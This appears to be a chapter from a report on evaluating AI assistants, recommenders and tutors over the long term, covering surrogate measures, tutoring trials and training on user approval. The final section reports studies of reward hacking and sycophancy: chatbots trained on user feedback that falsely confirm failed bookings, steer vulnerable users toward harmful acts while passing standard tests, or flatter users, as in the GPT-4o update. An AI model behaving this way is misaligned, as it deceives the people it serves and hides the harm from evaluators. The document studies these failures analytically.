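Few companies will wait nine years, or even three months, to decide whether to launch a new version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on the experience of people in industry, calls the simplest shortcut an "autosurrogate". The evaluator estimates the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, multiplying by a conversion factor if necessary.

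The right factor varies widely, so one taken from one service could be badly wrong for another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which extra audio ads reduced listening about three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested. At LinkedIn, however, learning added little to the immediate effect in the first three months.

A *surrogate index* combines several short-term measures. The evaluator first uses old records to learn how people's behaviour in their first weeks predicts some later outcome. She then applies this prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compares the groups:

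*predicted long-term effect = average of h(S) in group B − average of h(S) in group A*

Here *S* stands for a user's short-term measures, and *h(S)* is the average later outcome of past users with the same measures. Suppose 50% of past users who opened an assistant on four of their first 14 days were still subscribers a year later, compared with 70% of those who opened it on eight. If a new version raised everyone from four days to eight, the index would predict a rise of 20 percentage points in the share still subscribed after a year.

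That prediction needs two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out. *Surrogacy* means that once we know a user's short-term measures, knowing which version she had tells us nothing more about her later outcome. It would fail if the new version got its extra visits from an amusing voice that people tired of within a month. *Comparability* means that early behaviour relates to later outcomes in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records. Hohnhold and colleagues had some trouble of this kind. They could predict the long-term effects of many changes to Google's ads from the ads' quality, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

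The method can work well for small changes to a familiar product. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a check of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the versions that looked worth launching at 14 days no longer did at 63 days. But 63 days is short compared with the time it takes to form a taste. An adaptive system that slowly changed its users could also pass every test of this kind if the long-term outcome were itself a measure of use, such as viewing time.

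### A month with an AI assistant

Two large trials of AI assistants have lasted long enough to compare people's first reactions with their later ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warmest expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

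In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to four points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. Companies often train assistants on preferences that users express after a single conversation, when warmth appeals most. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the warm versions became more tedious or their users became harder to please.

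Other measures moved the other way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness averaged six points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month, more steeply with those versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect people's sadness at losing the chatbot when the study ended. At the end, people who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The month of conversation with the warm versions had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

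Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Some people would fall into this category by chance, because participants were sorted by whether each measure rose or fell. The difference between versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cold one.

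A separate group of 1,506 people used the chatbot once and answered further questions a month later. In this group, the warm versions had no detectable effect on interest in future companionship. When the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, 44% of those who had used it for a month did so, and their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had used it once. The comparison resembles Google's, but it is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to use the chatbot once or for a month.

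Half of the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed that it remembered, but this had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how attached to it they became.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that either affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral, and the rest used no AI. The topics often involved a questionable decision, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where an assistant's agreement might do harm.

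People rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family, on a seven-point scale. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller for people with the sycophantic AI than for the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted, so a one-week trial could have found it but couldn't have shown that it would last. People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

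Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI leads people to expect more from everyone else. If so, the system has changed the standard by which its users judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomized which AI people used, not how well understood they felt. The drop itself is small, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure.

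A short test would have favoured the sycophantic AI. When the same researchers had 500 other people try all three styles in brief conversations, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Dropout and moving targets

The longer a test runs, the more people leave it, and those who leave often have the strongest complaints. Suppose 100 people try each of two assistants. Everyone would rate assistant A at 7. Assistant B would get 8 from 70 people and 3 from the other 30, an average of 6.5. If 20 of B's unhappy users give up before the final survey, the average among those who remain is (70 × 8 + 10 × 3) / 80, or about 7.4, so B appears to be better than A.

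Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of the people who began using the chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, retained 76% of participants in a four-week study with only one conversation a week. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the AI groups dropped out, against 10% of those without an AI, who had only two surveys to complete. Dropout rates didn't detectably differ among the AI groups, which makes comparisons between them safer than comparisons with people who used no AI. But equal dropout rates can still hide a bias if people leave one version because they dislike it and the other because they are busy.

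On X, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues checked their results with *Lee bounds*. The analyst removes the highest answers from the group that kept more people until both groups have lost equal shares, then starts again and removes the lowest answers instead. The two results give a range for the true effect, as long as the treatment doesn't make some people leave and others stay. The researchers concluded that dropout didn't explain their findings.

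Paying people to stay in a trial reduces dropout, but it also hides how many would have chosen to stop using the system. Participants in all these assistant trials had agreed to keep talking to a chatbot for a study, and the two larger trials paid them for it. In ordinary life, some would have stopped after the second conversation.

Researchers can also lose track of people who are still in the experiment. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a 78-day experiment that kept each user in the same group throughout. But anyone who logged in or out, or reset their cookies, counted as a new user, even after months of exposure. Google also analyzed the results for only the user identifiers created before the experiment, which helps but leaves out people who often clear their cookies.

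Outside events affect both groups, so randomization still makes the comparison fair for the period of the test, but the result might differ in another period. Participants in the X experiment answered questions about the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine while both were in the news. In a quieter summer, the algorithm might have had fewer posts on such topics to show them.

Results are harder to interpret when the company changes the system during the test. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 election to make untrustworthy news less visible, while the study by Guess and colleagues was under way. That study had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta,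 Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Some of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods don't match exactly and that the two analyses define untrustworthy content differently.

Such studies take too long to repeat often. Google's studies of ad learning usually took about three months each, so even Google had very little data for its predictive models. With assistants, the product may also have changed by the time the results arrive. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Effects that depended on that model's manner may not apply to its successors, but an effect of constant agreement could recur with any assistant that agrees as readily.

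## How can a tutoring system be tested when learners misjudge their learning?

Tutoring is easier to evaluate than film recommendation or friendly conversation because the evaluator can check the user's judgment. If a pupil thinks a program has taught her to solve quadratic equations, the evaluator can test her without the program and use her score as an external criterion. Researchers have found that such scores sometimes contradict learners' own opinions.

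### Felt and measured learning

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. They randomly split each course into two groups, with instructors the students had never met. In a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture. The other group attempted the same problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Slides, handouts and solutions were identical, so the methods differed only in whether students tried the problems first.

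After each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then answered 12 multiple-choice questions, which one of the researchers had written from a list of learning objectives without seeing the course materials. The instructors never saw the questions.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class, so a university that chose its teaching methods by student survey would have picked the lecture.

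A learner can't directly observe how much she is learning, so she relies on signs such as how smoothly the class is going. When a lecturer works through a problem, each step looks obvious, and a student can easily mistake following the solution for being able to produce it. A student who has to try the problem first finds out what she can't do. Of 17 students interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active class disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues also cite an experiment with a five-minute video, in which people expected to remember less from a fumbling lecturer than from a fluent one but remembered just as much.

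Bjork and Yan (2014) describe "desirable difficulties", conditions that slow a learner's apparent progress but help her retain more. Two examples are spreading practice out over time and having to recall material in a test. A tutor that removed these difficulties would probably please its users. Chatbots are well suited to removing them, because they can explain almost anything clearly on request.

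Students who already knew more physics judged what they had learned more accurately. This is a problem for evaluating tutors by survey, because the learners who most need a tutor may be the least able to judge it.

However, evaluators can't correct the ratings by inverting them, because low ratings are no more a sign of good teaching than high ones. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a similar experiment with medical students, who felt that they learned more in the active sessions. Being further on in their education may have made them better judges. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports on another Harvard physics trial, in which students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class, in less time, and also felt more engaged.

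Teachers can also change the ratings. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning works and why it may not feel that way. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said that their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had significantly improved. The course had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the talk. The talk may have made students' judgments more accurate, but a similar talk from a tutoring company could also raise the ratings of a program that didn't work.

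### Practice scores and exam scores

A tutoring system can also raise pupils' scores while they use it, yet teach them nothing. Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then sat an exam without notes or computers.

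The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot had a short instruction to help students with the problem at hand. The third group had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

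| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The figures for the AI groups are the control average plus the estimated effect.) The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores. An evaluator with only the practice scores would have ranked the control group last, although that group did at least as well as the others on the exam.

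Pupils' opinions didn't reveal the problem. Right after each exam, they rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with the plain chatbot gave about the same ratings as the control group, despite doing worse. Those with the guarded tutor rated their own performance higher than the control group rated theirs, and they rated the practice session as more useful. Some of this may be lack of information rather than vanity, since pupils can't know how they would have done with a textbook, and asking them for more honest opinions wouldn't give them that information.

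Pupils who had the plain chatbot were also willing to give up about two minutes more exam time for AI help than the control group, and those who had the guarded tutor nearly four minutes more. This doesn't show that the AI had taught them anything, because the trade may be sensible just to get help with an exam.

Pupils most often asked the plain chatbot for the answer. When the researchers made the same request, the model was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their answers to the matching exam questions. Pupils had probably copied the solutions without following them, since some of the mistakes should have reappeared in the exam if they had studied them. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so copying from them would raise practice scores further and make those scores even less informative.

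The chatbot did harm even though teachers had designed each exam question to match a practice problem. But students took the exam immediately after practising, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasted. It also doesn't show whether the guarded tutor avoided harm by withholding answers or by having the right ones, because the researchers changed both at once. The title of the journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describes the result more fairly than the original title.

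### Immediate and delayed tests

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot could help. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only half could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another a week later.

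Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those who could not, and 3.9 points higher on the second. Their first essays were also better, by 0.34 standard deviations, but that alone would be poor evidence of learning because software classified 22 percentage points more of their text as written by AI. The essays they wrote a week later, without AI, were better by 0.24 standard deviations, though chance could more easily explain this difference (p = 0.083).

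Students who had simply let AI do the work wrote first essays that were 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their delayed second essays were 0.14 standard deviations worse. There were fewer than ten of these students, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start. Even so, an evaluator who graded only the first essays would have thought they had gained the most.

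Students without access to AI also guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points. Students with access guessed that it had raised theirs by 3.0 points, close to the measured effect of 3.9. They may have learned how little difference AI made by using it and then taking tests without it. But an accurate average can hide large individual errors, and both groups badly underestimated their own scores, guessing about 37% when the average was 51%.

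Contractor and Reyes also gathered 14 randomized trials, including the Turkish one, that compared students with and without AI and tested both groups without it. The table shows several of these trials alongside their own, with effects in standard deviations.

| Trial | Unassisted test | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, mathematics | Exam by teachers, matched to the practice problems | Straight after practice | −0.19 (plain chatbot), −0.01 (guarded tutor) |
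| Middlebury, technical topics | Questions for the study | Immediately, then a week later | 0.28, then 0.21 |
| Nigeria, English | Test for the study, and the school's regular exam | End of the programme | 0.24 and 0.21 |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | Final assessment | After eight weeks | 0.26 |
| China, physics | End-of-term exam | After five weeks of help with homework | 0.03 to 0.21, none significant |
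| Munich, programming | Supervised knowledge test | After a 90-minute exercise | −0.07 (guided tutor), −0.01 (ChatGPT) |
| Berlin, economics | 25-question exam for the study | After a study session | 0.34 (tutor throughout), 0.13 (tutor after ten minutes' reading) |

Scores during assisted work are a poor guide to scores on unassisted tests. In Munich, both AI tools raised scores on the exercise, but neither raised scores on the unassisted test. In an earlier trial with children learning to program, an AI code generator raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations but made no detectable difference to scores on an unassisted test immediately afterwards.

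Restricting how learners use an AI tutor doesn't reliably help. Students in Berlin gained more when the tutor was available throughout than when they had to read alone first. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners away from having AI do the work, and the steering raised later scores in four of them.

Delayed tests are still rare. Only one of the 14 trials is listed as having a separate retention test, given a week later. An exam after eight weeks of tutoring tests some material from the early weeks, but nobody knows how much of these gains would last through a summer holiday.

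*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. It reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. That margin is about as large as the whole effect of AI in the Nigeria or Sierra Leone trials. The result rules out a large advantage for human tutors, but not a smaller one that a school might still care about.

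*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group did not take the test. The trial understates Medly's effect if the extra dropouts in the control group were its weakest pupils, and overstates the effect if they were strong pupils who saw no point in staying.

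In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Google's LearnLM drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. Pupils taught this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors, but because a tutor checked every message, the trial doesn't show how they would have done with LearnLM alone.

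Most of these trials estimate the effect of having an AI tutor, not the effect of the tutor adapting to the student. To isolate adaptation, researchers need a comparison like one Contractor and Reyes mention from a high-school programming course. One group had a tutor that adjusted the order and difficulty of problems to each student, and the other had the same tutor with a fixed sequence of problems.

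### The tutor's own estimate

A tutoring system that chooses exercises to suit each pupil already uses the pupil's answers to estimate what she knows. A separate exam is still useful because the system influences those answers.

A classic method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and it tracks the probability *p* that she does. The method uses three other numbers. The guess rate *g* is the chance that she answers correctly without knowing the skill, and the slip rate *s* is the chance that she answers wrongly despite knowing it. The learning rate *t* is the chance that she learns the skill from one exercise. The tutor first revises *p* in light of her answer:

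*after a correct answer: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]*

*after a wrong answer: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]*

It then allows for the possibility that she has just learned the skill:

*new p = q + (1 − q)t*

Suppose the tutor starts with a 40% probability that a pupil can add fractions, with *g* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.2. If she answers correctly, the first formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, and allowing for learning raises this to 80%. Another correct answer raises it to about 96%. Many tutors treat 95% as mastery, so this one would move her on to the next skill.

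But suppose the tutor gives generous hints, and with their help a pupil who can't add fractions gets the right answer 70% of the time. The guess rate should then be 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the same two answers would justify a mastery estimate of only 70%. Unless someone adjusts the formula, the more the hints give away, the higher the mastery scores will be. The Turkish practice scores show how large this kind of error can get.

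The average mastery score of pupils who finish the course is even less informative. If a tutor keeps setting exercises until its estimate passes 95%, every pupil who finishes will have a score above 95%, whether or not the estimates are accurate. The standard formula also ignores forgetting, so a skill the pupil mastered in October still counts as mastered in June.

Engineers often check a tutoring system's model of a pupil by seeing how well it predicts the pupil's next answer. This is reasonable for a model that chooses the next exercise, but the pupil also gets hints for the next answer, so a short unassisted test is a better check. It also fits the layered approach to evaluation, which tests a system's inferences separately from its decisions.

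### A common test

Pupils who use an adaptive tutor answer different questions, so their percentages of correct answers aren't comparable. A tutor might aim for questions that each pupil gets right 80% of the time, because easier ones would bore her and harder ones would discourage her. If it succeeds, a beginner and an expert will both score 80%, and neither score will rise however much they learn.

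Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardized exams, can put answers to different questions on one scale. Its simplest model is

*chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))*

where *a* is the pupil's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A pupil who gets 80% right has an ability about 1.39 above the difficulty of her questions. If the beginner's questions have difficulty −1 and the expert's have difficulty 1, their abilities are about 0.39 and 2.39. On questions of difficulty 0, the model predicts that the beginner would get about 60% right and the expert about 92%.

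This calculation relies on knowing how difficult each question is, which test designers usually estimate from other people's answers. If a tutor has drilled its pupils on a particular kind of hard question, those questions are no longer as hard for them, and the formula will overrate their general ability. Comparing two tutors by their pupils' scores inside each program has the same problem, and it also favors the tutor with easier questions.

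Giving every learner the same test, with questions that no tutor has used, avoids both problems. The questions need to range widely in difficulty. Suppose a 13-year-old spends a term catching up on the arithmetic of 10-year-olds. On a test written for 13-year-olds, she might score close to zero both before and after the term, even though she has learned three years' work.

### Tests made for the study

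Even when all learners take the same test, the result depends on who wrote the test. Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review covered 50 controlled evaluations of *intelligent tutoring systems*, mostly adaptive programs from before chatbots. The median evaluation found a gain of 0.66 standard deviations in test scores. The average gain was 0.73 on tests developed locally, often by the researchers themselves, but only 0.13 on standardized tests.

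A sceptic would say these systems taught to the test. Someone who designs both a tutor and its test will tend to use the same wording, diagrams and kinds of problem in both. Pupils may then learn to solve those problems but not others that need the same skill.

A defender would say that standardized tests mostly cover material the tutor never taught, which can greatly reduce the measured effect. Suppose a tutor teaches only fractions and raises pupils' success on fraction questions from 50% to 80%. A 20-question fractions test will show a gain of six questions. If scores on it have a standard deviation of five questions, the effect size is 1.2 standard deviations. A national test with 40 questions, only four of them on fractions, will show a gain of 1.2 questions. If its standard deviation is eight questions, the effect size is 0.15. The pupils have learned the same amount in both cases,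 but the first effect size is eight times the second.

An evaluator can't tell from total scores which explanation is right, but often can by looking at the four fraction questions separately. If pupils improve by 30 percentage points on those, the national test has only diluted the gain. If they don't improve at all on questions they haven't seen in the tutor's format, the sceptic has a good case. Both explanations may be partly true. Evaluations that use standardized tests may also differ in other ways, for example by running in ordinary classrooms where teachers use the tutor less than its designers intended.

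Not all recent AI trials show this gap. In a trial in Nigeria, the effect was almost as large on the school's regular exam as on the test for the study. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many studies, found no significant difference in effect between measurement tools. This is only weak evidence that the effects are the same, because such comparisons often have too few studies in each category to detect a difference.

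The physics test used by Deslauriers and colleagues is a good model, because its author knew the objectives of the course but not how the instructors had taught it. AI tutors call for an extra precaution, since a model that has seen the test could coach pupils on its questions. *StudentBench* gave tutors each student's mistakes on the first test but withheld the final test, and instructed the AI tutors not to speculate about its contents. Lenient marking is another risk with essays and long answers, which is why Bastani and colleagues hired graders from outside the school.

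### What an exam leaves out

A good exam can show that a pupil has learned to add fractions, but not whether she will willingly do so again. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes three randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading while they had it. Afterwards, they did worse without it and gave up sooner. An exam would show the worse performance, but not whether a pupil gave up or tried and failed, because both would be marked wrong.

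Better teaching can also be less appealing. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that students in classes with a lot of group activity were less likely to find the course material useful or important, by 0.16 standard deviations. The data come from a survey, so the classes may have differed in other ways. But a method that raised this year's physics scores and put some students off physics would look like a success if judged only by a year-end exam. At Middlebury, the students with AI learned more and seemed to enjoy themselves more (p = 0.063), so learning and enjoyment don't always conflict.

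Evaluators can measure some of this without asking for opinions. They can time how long a pupil works on a hard problem before giving up, or give her a free hour and see whether she opens a book on the subject. Curiosity is harder to score. A questionnaire would reintroduce response shift, because a pupil's idea of what "interesting" means may have changed after a year with an entertaining tutor.

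Schools can also record later choices, such as how many pupils take physics the following year. These records take a long time to collect, and they include no correct answer to judge the choices against. If a tutor persuades a pupil to give up history for physics, her physics exam can show how well she has learned physics, but not whether she was right to switch.

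## What happens when a system is trained on its users' approval?

A pupil who overrates her tutor can find out from an exam, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her job has no similar check on the answer. Companies therefore rely largely on whether she liked it, and they also use her approval to train the assistant's next version. Inflated ratings make test results misleading, and when companies train on them, they also reward the assistant for whatever inflated them, so the next version does more of it.

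### From a heart to a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a *reward model*, a program that scores the chatbot's replies during training in place of a person. They trained it on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the chance that a user would give a reply a heart.

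The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Repeating this thousands of times is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of paid experts, scored the replies for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues varied the weight given to hearts and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

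| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness, by the experts' reward model | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye when nobody was leaving, in some conversations in every reply. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want.

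The 28% rise is good evidence that the training increased hearts. The 9.7% rise is less certain. The researchers randomized users, who may each have sent many prompts, but the analysis treats every prompt as independent.

The benefit of the extra hearts is less clear. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But people may both give hearts and come back because they like the chatbot, so getting more hearts might not keep more users. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users can rarely check a pleasant answer against the facts.

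### Why changing the user can pay

A reply affects its own reward in two ways, because the user judges it after it has already influenced her:

*reward = R(reply, the user's state of mind after reading it)*

A reply can get a higher approval score by being better, by appealing to a weakness the user already had, such as a fondness for praise, or by changing what the user believes or expects. Training is based only on these scores, so it strengthens whichever method scores highest among the replies the system happens to try, even if nobody intends any manipulation.

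A system can gain more by changing its users when its training counts later ratings as well as immediate ones. Suppose one assistant would get a 7 from a user on each of four days. Another would get a 5 on the first day, but its first reply would make her less demanding, and she would give it a 9 on each of the next three days. Training on the first day's rating would favour the first assistant, while training on the four-day total would favour the second, by 32 to 28. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that maximized long-run value also moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy.

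The argument predates today's chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, connect it to a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues on "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a system changes the conditions it will later encounter. They also cite Kasirzadeh and Evans, who showed in 2023 that recommenders can have an incentive to influence users in harmful ways.

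### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the argument on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process.

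In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was confirming bookings that didn't exist. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

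In another setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with background about the user. This background usually hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

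This kind of personalization is hard to detect from averages. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. A standard test that includes no such users would miss the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

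The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could have reassured an evaluator who relied on them. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

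These simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had designed them to. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond this way. They also show more clearly that a chatbot can exploit users' weaknesses than that it can change users. They came closest to showing a changed rater with simulated users who were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying a cigarette. If these users went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. They also tried training for approval over as many as ten exchanges, which should strengthen the incentive to change users, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm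 than training over one or two.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

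OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company already rewarded the model for correct answers and safety, among other things. It believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of its users also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and the company published no figures that would let outsiders separate the causes.

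Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for launch measured. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

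The A/B test may have measured users' approval accurately, but it was a poor check on the training. Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so the same bias affected both steps. The episode is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed its users' standards, because the update may only have catered to a liking for agreement that people already had.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that pleases people today and disappoints them next month. But a longer period also gives an assistant more time to lower its users' standards,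 and training on total long-run satisfaction would reward it for doing so.

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain how. It said the main measure of success was whether people leave having done what they came to do. This is a better measure than a thumbs up, provided the assistant hasn't changed the user's goal. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But, as with Netflix's retention figures, people may also return out of habit or dependence.

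Companies could instead ask people other than the user to rate the answers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A paid rater has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at another person, and Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the rater to exploit. But paid raters may not want what users want, which is why Meta trained on hearts.

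Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has more recently measured sycophancy without relying on users' approval. It used an automatic classifier to check, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate in conversations where people sought personal guidance. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6. These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, but a user's pleasure in an answer can't directly raise them.

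### What Claude's users approved of

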